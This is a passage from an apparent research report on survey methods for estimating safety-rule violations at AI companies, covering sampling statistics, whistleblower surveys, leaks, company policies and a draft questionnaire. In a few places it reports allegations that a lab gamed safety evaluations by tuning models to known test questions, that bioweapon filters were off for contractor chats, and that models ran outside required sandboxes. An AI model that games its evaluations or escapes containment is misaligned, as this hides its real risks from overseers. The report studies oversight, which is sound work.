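A researcher can also learn about people who did not reply by choosing some of them at random and trying much harder to reach them. If 480 employees did not reply, the researcher could pick 60 and offer each a private telephone call, payment and a much shorter questionnaire. Concentrating on a few people makes this effort practical. The choice must be random because those who are easiest to persuade may resemble the people who have already answered.

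Suppose all 60 reply and 12 of them (20%) witnessed a violation. At that rate, 96 of the 480 who didn't reply at first would be witnesses. Adding the 32 from the original replies gives 128 witnesses among the 800 current staff, or 16% instead of 10%. Because the follow-up sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 22%, but the estimate no longer depends on silent employees resembling those who replied.

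Some of the 60 will refuse again. If 40 reply and 8 of them say yes, anywhere from none to all of the other 20 could be witnesses. Sampling error aside, the share of current staff who are witnesses is then between 12% and 32%, compared with a range of 4% to 64% before the follow-up.

A survey in rural Uganda shows how many people a follow-up may fail to reach. In *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*, McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012) drew a random sample of 300 male household heads whom their main survey had missed, and interviewed 164 (55%). The missed men knew fewer other household heads, since men in the main survey knew an average of 12.1, compared with an estimated 9.2 for the whole population. Employees who feel guilty about a violation may be harder to persuade to take part, because being a household head is nothing to hide.

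Follow-up also requires a record of who has replied. The separate postcard that Murdoch and colleagues tested would provide one without linking names to answers. Repeated calls may still alarm people who stayed silent out of fear, which is a good reason to have outside researchers make them.

### Recruiting through colleagues

If no list of former staff exists, people who have already answered may know how to find them. In respondent-driven sampling, the researcher starts with a few insiders, called seeds, and gives each a small number of coupons to pass on to other insiders. Those who take part get coupons of their own, and recruitment continues in waves. The researcher usually pays people both for answering and for each successful recruit. Recruiters pass on the invitations themselves, so they don't have to give the researcher any names. An online version can be anonymous, according to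 *Conflict-attributable mortality in Tigray Region, Ethiopia*, which used one to survey Tigrayans living abroad.

People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so the usual estimate gives each respondent a weight of one divided by d, the number of insiders he or she knows:

estimate = Σ(x/d) / Σ(1/d)

where x is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Suppose 60 respondents know 20 insiders each, and 12 of them say yes, while 40 respondents know five each, and 2 say yes. The raw figure is 14%. After weighting, the yeses add up to 12/20 + 2/5 = 1, and all the answers add up to 60/20 + 40/5 = 11, so the estimate is 9.1%.

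Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling*, list six assumptions behind this method:

- Respondents choose at random among their contacts.
- They report the number of contacts correctly.
- The same person could enter the sample more than once.
- Everyone in the target population belongs to one connected network.
- Recruitment continues for enough waves, typically six or more, for the choice of seeds to stop mattering.
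- Contacts are mutual, so that if one person names another, the other would name the first.

The third assumption is a particular problem in a single company. Nobody completes the survey twice, and *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2009) shows that this can cause substantial bias when the sample includes a large share of the population.

Researchers have used the method to study rule violations at work. *Broken Laws, Unprotected Workers* describes a 2008 survey of 4,387 low-wage workers in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, designed to reach people whom ordinary surveys miss, such as unauthorised immigrants and workers paid in cash. *Workplace violations in three US cities* (2012) explains that the researchers asked in detail about hours and pay so that workers could report a breach without knowing the law. But the seeds were active and influential workers whom the researchers already knew. Scott-Curtis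 (2024), in *Design and Analysis of a Novel Respondent-Driven Sampling Methodology*, argues that the seeds' social circles were probably unusual too, and that workers who have experienced violations tend to know each other.

Such a bias can fade slowly, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of the company's 400 former staff resigned over skipped checks and stayed friends. Everyone has the same number of contacts, but 90% of this group's contacts are within the group. If all the seeds belong to the group and everyone recruits at random from their contacts, the group will still supply 74% of recruits in the third wave and 57% in the sixth, though it is only 25% of former staff. The weights do not correct this, because they are all equal when everyone has the same number of contacts.

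Scott-Curtis proposes choosing the seeds at random from the general workforce and letting each respondent recruit only people from other workplaces, at most one or two per industry. A researcher studying one company could adapt this by choosing seeds from different teams and asking each to invite people who worked on other teams.

Estimates from respondent-driven sampling vary a great deal even under ideal conditions. Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, simulated the method on 85 real social networks, 84 of them in American schools, with every participant recruiting at random and reporting contacts correctly. Averaged over 10,000 repetitions per network, the estimates were almost exactly right. But a single estimate typically had a variance about 6 times that of a simple random sample of the same size in the schools, and 11 times in the other network, which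 included many sex workers and drug injectors. If the variance is 10 times as large, 500 respondents give only as much precision as a simple random sample of 50. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 62% of the time in the schools and 52% of the time in the other network.

In Uganda, McCreesh and colleagues compared the method with a census of 2,402 household heads. They recruited 927, and the sample was broadly representative, though younger and richer men were underrepresented. The weights were meant to correct such imbalances, but they brought the estimates closer to the truth in only 31% to 37% of comparisons. The confidence intervals contained the true value between 50% and 74% of the time. McCreesh and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the method as a potentially superior form of convenience sampling. That also seems a fair way to treat it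 when looking for former staff, because it can reach people whom no list includes but its margin of error is unreliable.

Statisticians have tried two ways to handle failures of the first assumption. Reinoso, Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Inference from multivariate differential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling data*, use respondents' choices of recruits to estimate their preferences, such as for friends of a similar age, and adjust the weights to account for them. Respondents must also describe the contacts they did not invite. Visokay and colleagues instead asked Bangladeshi garment workers for their contacts' telephone numbers and chose at random whom to call. They report less bias than with ordinary recruitment, but recommend the approach only for groups that carry little stigma. A survey about violations would have to ask frightened employees for their colleagues' telephone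 numbers.

### Counting violations found by two sources

When the aim is to count violations instead of people, a second source can show how many the survey missed. Capture-recapture comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them and see how many of the next catch already have a mark. Suppose the company's staff report 12 different violations in a survey, the company has disclosed 10, and 4 appear in both sources. The survey found 4 of the 10 disclosed violations, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the others, its 12 violations are 40% of the total, which is therefore 30:

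estimate = (12 × 10)/4 = 30

The two sources together contain 18 different violations, so the method implies that 12 more appear in neither.

With such small numbers, a single match can change the estimate substantially. If three violations had appeared in both sources, the estimate would have been 40, and if five had, it would have been 24.

The calculation also assumes that a violation's appearance in one source doesn't change its chance of appearing in the other. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes dependence that arises because the sources communicate from dependence that arises from the events themselves. If an employee remembers a violation only because the company disclosed it, the dependence is of the first kind. Even when the sources work separately, some violations are easier to find than others. Sun, Van Baelen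 and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, mention cancer registries that compare death certificates with hospital records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases.

This kind of overlap makes the estimate too low, which *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) describes as a common problem in public health. Suppose the company had 42 violations. Two were so well known that both sources include them. Of the 40 obscure ones, the survey found a quarter (10) and the company disclosed a fifth (8), with 2 in both. The survey's total is again 12, the company's is 10 and the overlap is 4, so the estimate is again 30, which is 12 too low.

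If the researcher can tell which violations were well known, calculating the well-known and obscure ones separately corrects the estimate. The well-known ones give (2 × 2)/2 = 2 and the obscure ones give (10 × 8)/2 = 40, which add up to the correct 42. This method assumes only that the two sources are independent among similar cases, the weaker assumption that *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) uses. Violations that nobody witnessed or recorded still go uncounted.

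When the researcher cannot sort the violations, Sun and colleagues suggest stating how strong the dependence might be and reporting the resulting range. They measure it by an odds ratio, here the odds that the survey finds a disclosed violation divided by the odds that it finds an undisclosed one. Since 8 violations appear only in the survey and 6 only in the disclosures,

number in neither source = odds ratio × (8 × 6)/4

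An odds ratio of 1 gives the original total of 30, a ratio of 2 gives 42, and a ratio of 4 gives 66. The ratio can also be below 1, for instance if staff leave out violations because the company has already admitted them. At 0.5, the total falls to 24.

Capture-recapture requires the researcher to recognise the same violation in both sources, whereas the multiplicity estimator needs only the number of potential witnesses to each event. Recognising a violation usually takes a date, a team and some description of what happened, which may be enough to identify the person who reported it. Vaguer answers protect people better but make matches easier to miss, and each missed match raises the estimate. Hard garbling doesn't help, because an artificial yes doesn't correspond to a real violation that could be matched. One compromise is for an outside team to match the reports, publish only the three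 totals and destroy the descriptions.

### What a report must state

Readers can judge a prevalence estimate only if they know who is missing from it. Dominitz and Manski describe a New York Times article from May 2024 whose headline announced that Trump was leading in five key states. About 1% of the voters whom interviewers tried to reach had answered, which the article mentioned briefly near the end, without discussing the possible bias. A report on an insider survey should put the following information next to its main figure:

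- The target population, with its size and the period in question. For the invented company, this could be the 1,200 people who worked there between two stated dates.
- The sampling frame, including where the list came from and whom it leaves out, such as contractors.
- The response in each group, as numbers of people. In this case, 320 of 800 current staff replied and 32 said yes, while 100 of 400 former staff replied and 25 said yes.
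- A sensitivity table, which shows how the estimate changes with different assumptions about the people who did not reply.

A survey that recruited through contacts should also report how it chose the seeds, how many waves followed and whether the estimates had settled by the last one. *Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling* notes that many studies leave out information readers need to check the method's assumptions. *Values and preferences of female sex workers in Zimbabwe* followed STROBE-RDS, a reporting guideline for such surveys, and checked whether its results had converged over six waves and whether the women's networks were disconnected.

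For the invented company, the sensitivity table could look like this:

| Assumption about people who did not reply | Current staff who witnessed a violation | Former staff who witnessed a violation | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None witnessed one | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Half the rate of respondents in their group | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| The same rate as respondents in their group | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Twice the rate of respondents in their group | 16% | 44% | 25% |
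| All witnessed one | 64% | 81% | 70% |

The top and bottom rows are the limits if we assume nothing, and the middle row is the ordinary weighted estimate. A follow-up could show which row is most realistic. In the earlier example, where 20% of the silent current staff turned out to be witnesses, the fourth row would be the most realistic for that group.

The table treats every recorded answer as true, so the report also needs figures that allow for false denials. For example, if only half of the witnesses who replied had admitted what they saw, the 15% in the middle row would become 30%.

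## What insiders at AI companies have been asked so far

No published survey appears to estimate how many people at AI companies have taken or seen a safety shortcut. Campaigners and researchers have mostly asked insiders whether they know how to report a concern and how dangerous they think AI is. Other information from insiders has reached the public through interviews, leaks, resignations and open letters.

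### AIWI's first survey

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a Berlin non-profit that supports people who want to raise concerns at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. Its founder, Karl Koch, described its first survey in 2025 on *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI made a separate survey link for each company and shared these through its network and by approaching people directly. It then issued an open call, which Koch repeated to the podcast's listeners. The survey did not collect names or contact details.

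Koch reported four main results:

- 55% of respondents worked at companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy, but did not know that it existed or where to find it.
- About half had low confidence in their own ability to judge risks.
- More than 90% did not know of any organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- All of them had little or no confidence that a government would understand their concerns or act on them.

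Koch did not say how many people had answered when he presented these figures. AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, also quotes from the answers without saying how many there were. If there were 20 respondents, 55% would be 11 people, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 32% to 77%. With 200 respondents, it would run from 48% to 62%.

Even those intervals assume a random sample, but AIWI's respondents came from its own contacts and from people who had heard its appeal. Nobody knows how many insiders saw a link and ignored it. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, nevertheless presented the result about policies as true of most insiders at frontier companies.

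It is hard to say which way the sample is biased. People who distrust their employer's reporting channels have more reason to fill in such a survey. But AIWI is a whistleblower support organisation, so the people its network reaches should be more likely than their colleagues to know of such organisations. If more than 90% of them knew of none, awareness among other staff is probably no better.

The result about judging risks matters for any later survey of safety shortcuts, because employees who can't tell a serious concern from a trivial one will give unreliable answers when asked whether they have seen "a safety concern". They may still know whether a particular test took place. The result about policies suggests that a company shouldn't take few internal reports as evidence that little is wrong.

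Some of the written answers have appeared in print. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an employee who expected that using official channels would lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. Koch read nearly the same sentence on the podcast and said it had been rephrased. The rewording protects the employee, but it means the published quotations may not be exact.

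Wilson and colleagues, including Koch, listed the survey as "upcoming" in June 2025 and promised a full analysis within months. The analysis does not seem to have appeared as of October 2026.

### The 2026 survey with Coventry University

AIWI's second survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. The core part takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer.

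AIWI's privacy measures address several of the risks that factory workers and other employees face. AIWI says it records no IP addresses, uses no cookies, and stores any contact details separately from the answers. It asks people to respond from a personal device on a private network, and provides a QR code for anyone who opens the page on a work computer. It also says it won't compare or rank companies, so nobody can help or hurt their employer by distorting an answer.

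Since the survey is anonymous, AIWI has to check indirectly that respondents work where they claim to. It uses four methods:

- It distributes some links in ways that give a first indication of who is answering.
- It looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey.
- It asks trivial questions that only somebody inside these organisations could answer.
- After collecting the data, it removes responses whose answers conflict in ways that suggest bad faith.

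These checks should keep out most casual impostors, but they are in tension with the privacy promises. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey page, but later on the same page it says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may be compatible if the monitoring covers only timing and navigation, but a cautious engineer would want to know whether it does. Correctly answering a trivia question that only one company's staff can answer also reveals a respondent's employer, even if they chose not to name it. Without cookies or IP addresses, AIWI will struggle to notice an employee who responds twice.

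The survey leaves out former staff and contractors, which could bias an estimate in either direction, as the earlier examples showed. A bigger limitation is that its answers could show how many respondents would stay silent about a shortcut, but not how many shortcuts there were. AIWI lists the survey's themes as awareness of concerns that people could raise, barriers to speaking up, how people evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to be public yet.

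A third source has the same limitation. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves during meetings because they feared for their reputations. The finding doesn't distinguish silence about a vague worry from silence about a broken rule.

### Interviews with chosen insiders

Interviews can produce more detail about conduct than these surveys have. In 2024 Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department based on conversations with more than 200 experts. According to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024), the experts included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, so the total is not a count of insiders alone.

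Gladstone passed on some of the employees' concerns without naming the employees or their companies. One person described what the report called a "lax approach to safety" at their lab, and another thought their lab's containment measures were insufficient. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab's practices judged that the lab was gaming safety evaluations by adjusting models to pass tests whose questions it knew in advance.

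The last allegation describes something close to a safety shortcut. The interviews were a reasonable way to learn that this might be happening, but they cannot show how common it is. Readers don't know how many employees Gladstone asked about evaluations or whether several of them worked at the same lab. Since the lab is anonymous, it could not answer the accusation.

The non-profit Palisade Research has more recently filmed interviews with 22 people and published 12 of them, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article about the series, notes that Palisade itself calls the sample unrepresentative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.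 Only one of the 12 had worked at Anthropic.

Several of them estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at 10% or more. For comparison, Smartmania cites a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Its response rate is known, at about a tenth (1,489 replies), and the median answer to a question about extinction or permanent severe harm to humanity was 10%. But a forecast of extinction is an opinion about the future, and a researcher who gives a high figure may work at a company that follows all its safety rules.

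### Leaks to journalists

AIWI has also collected cases in which insiders spoke to the press anonymously. Its *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and classifies 16 of them as related to AI safety. The number of insiders per case ranges from one to more than 30.

An insider appears in this tally only if they approached or answered a journalist, an outlet published the story, and AIWI selected it. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and selected 22, which include the 16 cases here and six named whistleblowers. It relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them.

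AIWI also uses a broad definition of safety. Its 16 cases include delays in building OpenAI's data centres, the departure of half of xAI's founders, and subpoenas that OpenAI sent to non-profit critics. Only a few describe a company leaving out or weakening a safety step. In the clearest example, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions rather than the ones it released. This counts as a safety shortcut, as defined here, only if OpenAI had committed to longer tests or to testing the final version.

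The share of 16 in 30 is thus the share of safety stories among the leaks that AIWI selected. It does not measure the share of staff who saw a violation, or the share of safety steps that a company skipped. AIWI lists seven cases for OpenAI, six for xAI, two for Meta and one for Anthropic, but these counts are also an unreliable way to compare companies, because journalists may have better sources at OpenAI.

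### Resignations and staff letters

The best-known resignation of 2026 is Jacob Coxon's. He had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he said neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were caught in a race. Two senior researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported some of what he said about the risks.

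These are serious criticisms from people in a position to know, but they are about the companies' strategy and the danger of the technology, not about specific safety steps that somebody skipped. Marks also claimed that more senior employees are more concerned. Unlike a social media post, a survey with a staff list could test that claim.

Nolan also describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024, but that open letter asked for companies to let staff voice concerns about risks, not for a way to slow development.

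### Why these counts cannot give a prevalence

A prevalence needs a denominator, the number of people who could have answered yes. For leaks and resignations, nobody asked the people who kept quiet, so their silence could mean that they saw nothing or that they saw something and said nothing. The number of public accounts is roughly

accounts = staff × share who saw a violation × share of those who go public

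Suppose 20 employees of a 2,000-person company publicly describe a violation. That would happen if 1% of the staff had seen one and all of them spoke out, or if 20% had seen one and 5% of them spoke out. The accounts fit both cases equally well. If true, they show only that at least one violation occurred.

With a letter, a researcher could at least divide the number of signatures by the number of staff. If the six companies in AIWI's survey had 10,000 eligible employees in total, 1,300 signatures would be 13%, and if they had 30,000, about 4%. But this would only be the share who signed, and the rest include people who disagreed, people who agreed but were afraid to sign, and people who never saw the letter. Since the letter asked for a change of policy, a researcher also couldn't tell from a signature whether the signer ever saw a colleague break a rule.

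Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. AIWI says it found more anonymous cases in one year than named cases in nearly a decade. Violations may have increased, but so have the AI workforce and press interest in it, and AIWI may have searched recent news more thoroughly. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which drew on interviews with a dozen employees, gives an example of a concern that was familiar to one employee before it became public. After Coxon resigned, this Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that "It's what we've all been saying" and that it was now public.

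### Exit agreements and the fear of dismissal

Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement. AIWI adds that this was 85% of his family's net worth, and cites a post on the forum LessWrong claiming that such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees.

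OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and The Information reports that the company has since removed the policy. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, that it now has only mutual non-disparagement clauses with employees. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict some public statements, but not reports within the company or to regulators.

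A survey that includes people who left OpenAI before the change should therefore ask whether they are still bound by an agreement, or believe they are. Employees who own shares still have a financial motive, even though the clause was abolished. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan reports that their valuations could exceed $1 trillion.

Current staff must also consider the risk of dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that further firings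 at OpenAI expose the risks of self-policing. Koch campaigns for whistleblower protection and is not neutral, but employees may draw the same conclusion whatever the reason for the dismissals.

In one case in AIWI's collection, a single anonymous source said that OpenAI gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have leaked information in news articles. If that is right, a company could use the same method to work out which employees could have written a detailed survey answer that a researcher publishes.

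### What the companies say about their reporting channels

The companies describe their internal channels more favourably than their critics do. Five answered the Future of Life Institute's questions in November 2025, although one of them, the Chinese developer Z.ai, declined to answer those about whistleblowing. The table shows some of the answers from the other four.

| | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
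|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | No | No, but more to follow | Yes, citing Google's code of conduct |
| Does it cover breaches of the company's own safety framework? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, no safeguards specified | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards |
| Does it protect reports to outsiders? | Broadly | Only to regulators | Broadly | Broadly |

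All four said they protect people who report in good faith, even if they are mistaken, and that the staff who handle complaints can investigate senior managers without anyone's approval. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies also cover misleading statements about AI capabilities and pressure to compromise safety standards. If these channels work as described, an employee who sees a shortcut can report it safely, and the company may correct it without any outsider hearing of it, so an absence of leaks could be a good sign.

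Some of the rules have changed since. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its policy, and The Information describes a later update by OpenAI that followed similar steps by Anthropic. OpenAI had already set up a hotline for anonymous concerns by the time of the 2024 letter, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

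Written policies do not show how often staff use the channels or what happens to those who do. When AIWI compared six companies in 2025, none published figures on either. A count of reports would not measure how common violations are, but researchers could check survey answers against it. Companies also vary in how open they are to outside questions. Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies. Researchers who survey staff without their employer's consent can expect some companies to object.

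### Which disclosures the law protects

The United States still has no federal protection specifically for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before it. In some cases, employees can rely on more general laws. Wilson and colleagues explain that securities law protects people who report that a company has misled its investors, and that OpenAI employees used this route in July 2024, arguing that breaking public promises about safety was a form of securities fraud. By that reasoning, employees of a company that made no such promises would have no fraud of this kind to report.

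In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first US state law with whistleblower protections specifically for AI. Transformer reports that it covers a narrower group of employees than a bill the governor vetoed a year earlier, and sets a higher threshold for the information they may disclose. A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and Koch expected it to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

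These laws mostly cover illegal conduct, but a safety shortcut can also break a public promise or an internal rule. In the 2025 post *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, AIWI argued that employees who report a breach of their company's own safety policy have no protection unless the company has given them rights they can enforce in court. AIWI wrote this before California passed SB 53, which may have changed this for some staff there.

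Wilson and colleagues distinguish reports to an employer, reports to a government body and public disclosures, and they count anything told to another outsider as public. An employee who describes an incident to a university researcher would therefore be making a public disclosure, the kind that the companies' confidentiality clauses are most likely to restrict. An anonymous yes or no reveals much less, and a company would have difficulty showing that it disclosed a secret, but an employee who has just read the confidentiality agreement may still not want to take the risk.

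## Designing a survey of safety shortcuts at an AI company

The survey below and its company of 1,200 people are hypothetical, but the rules the survey asks about come from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

### When a departure counts as a shortcut

Before counting a departure from a promised or required safety step as a shortcut, a researcher has to establish four things:

- A written rule required a specific step.
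- The rule was in force on that date and covered that model or activity.
- Staff left the step out, took it late, did a weaker version of it or described it wrongly.
- Nobody with the power to grant an exception under that rule had granted one beforehand.

An exception that the rule allows is therefore not a shortcut, but a manager's approval doesn't always count as such an exception. If the company made a public promise without reserving a right to waive it, breaking the promise is a shortcut, no matter how senior the person who approved it. An employee who thinks a rule is too weak, but knows that colleagues followed it, has not seen a shortcut.

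Much of what companies publish about safety is too loose for anyone to break. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements but calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic can also revise the goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives those it has completed or "meaningfully modified". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). But it describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still writing the framework that would turn such practices into rules.

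Other commitments give the company a choice. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to follow that description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Anthropic may therefore switch the safeguard off if it reports doing so, and the shortcut would be to switch it off without reporting it.

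### Five questions about published commitments

The questions in the table cover things an employee could have observed. Anthropic's commitments come from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's come from its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for models with dangerous capabilities, and from *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, which describes how it handles models from training to release.

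| Published commitment | Question about a stated period | Who could know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports will cover "capability and alignment evaluations" and their results | Did a Risk Report present an evaluation as complete that staff had skipped, cut short or run on a different version of the model? | Evaluation staff |
| Anthropic will "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations" | Did staff switch off or weaken a safeguard described in one Risk Report, without the next report mentioning it? | Engineers who run the safeguard, and perhaps its users |
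| Anthropic will "disclose the existence of each redaction made in the public version" | Did the company remove a result from the public version without saying that it had removed something? | People who read the unredacted report |
| OpenAI does "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the risks "are sufficiently minimized" | Did the company release a model it had rated High before a safeguard it had decided on was working? | Safety and release staff |
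| OpenAI says it will "contain models in sandboxed environments" during research | Did you run a model outside the sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that company rules required? | Anyone who runs models |

OpenAI's promise about High capability needs the most rewording to become a survey question, because employees can disagree about whether a risk is "sufficiently minimized". The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, only recommends safeguards, so a decision against one may be legitimate. The question therefore asks about safeguards the company had decided on.

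Only the sandbox question is about the respondent's own conduct. Some people will have broken such a rule without noticing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company is building controls to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations". An employee who did this unknowingly will truthfully answer no, as would an athlete who unknowingly took a contaminated supplement.

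For the other four questions, respondents choose one of five answers:

- My work would not have let me know.
- I could have known, and I know of no case.
- Yes, and nobody with the power to allow it had done so.
- Yes, but somebody with that power had allowed it beforehand.
- Yes, but I don't know whether anybody had allowed it.

In a separate question, respondents rate the rule as too weak, about right or too strict. Critics of the rule can record their view there, so they are less tempted to report a breach in protest.

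### Naming the document and the version

Anti-doping rules also change, but an athlete can usually find out which list applies in a given season. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Before the latest change, it had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but now it must share them with at least 200 employees. Withholding part of a report from an employee with regular clearance would have broken the rule on July 7 but not on July 9, provided that 200 others received the whole text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on policy changes since the previous report, which would help a researcher date each rule. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

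A company may also have several sets of rules at once. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy organisation Encode claims that this framework contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If he is right, an act could break Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking its compliance framework. Each survey question must therefore name the document, the version and the dates, and preferably quote the rule.

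### One decision known to a few people

Each athlete decides separately whether to take a drug, and knows what he or she did. A safety shortcut at an AI company may be a single decision, such as releasing a model before a test is finished. Perhaps five people know about the decision, but only one of them made it. The share of staff who took a shortcut is then a poor measure of how much safety work the company left undone.

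Companies also divide sensitive work into compartments, so most staff cannot answer most of the questions. Suppose 360 people reply to the question about weakened safeguards. Of these, 240 say their work would not have let them know, and 87 could have known but know of no case. Another 18 report a shortcut, 6 report an authorised exception, and 9 don't know whether anybody gave permission. The 18 are 5% of all respondents but 15% of the 120 who could have known. If the 9 unclear cases were also shortcuts, the figures would be 7.5% and 22.5%. Reporting only the 5% would be misleading because it counts the 240 people who could not have known as if they had seen no shortcuts.

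For organisational decisions, counting steps would be more useful than counting people. The researcher uses the published rules and the release calendar to list every step due in the period, for example eight evaluations for each of five models. If insiders credibly report that staff skipped four of these 40 steps, the shortcut rate is at least 10%. It could be higher, because other skipped steps may have had no witness willing to report them. However, the survey has to ask about each model separately to match answers to steps, and this makes witnesses easier to identify.

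### Whom to list, and who should hold the list

The target population is everyone who did technical work at the company, or prepared its safety reports, between two fixed dates. For Anthropic, July 8 to December 31, 2026 would be a sensible period if the company does not amend its policy again before the year ends. The period includes the August Risk Report. Anthropic promises a new report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. The survey should start after that, because nobody can say whether the next report left out a weakened safeguard until it is published.

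In the invented company, the 1,200 people are 850 current employees, 150 who left during the period and 200 contractors. The researcher invites all of them and records each person's role as evaluation and safety, model development, or everything else, because finer categories would expose individuals. People who changed roles choose the one they held for most of the period.

Contractors belong on the survey list because they may work under different safeguards from everyone else. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A contractor might have noticed that a dangerous request went through without knowing that a filter should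 have stopped it.

The company has the best records on all three groups, although it may need to get contractors' addresses from staffing agencies. But employees may not trust a survey from their employer, and the employer could leave critics off the list. A regulator could require lists from every company on the same terms, if the law gave it that power. An outside group can assemble names from public profiles without anyone's consent, but it will miss people without one.

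An independent auditor could reduce these problems. The company would give the full list to an outside survey team, and the auditor would compare it with the staff directory and payroll. The survey team would send the invitations and never tell the company who replied. At Anthropic, six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, already have access to internal systems that is similar to what employees have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Such a team might be able to check the list, though Anthropic would probably have to agree to this use of staff records.

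Former employees need to know what they are allowed to say. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. The survey invitation should quote that promise, since people who signed an agreement years ago may not know about it.

### What 360 replies can show

Suppose 360 of the 1,200 people reply and 5% of them know of a shortcut. If everyone answers a direct question honestly, 18 say yes. The 95% margin of error is

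1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/360) = 2.3 percentage points

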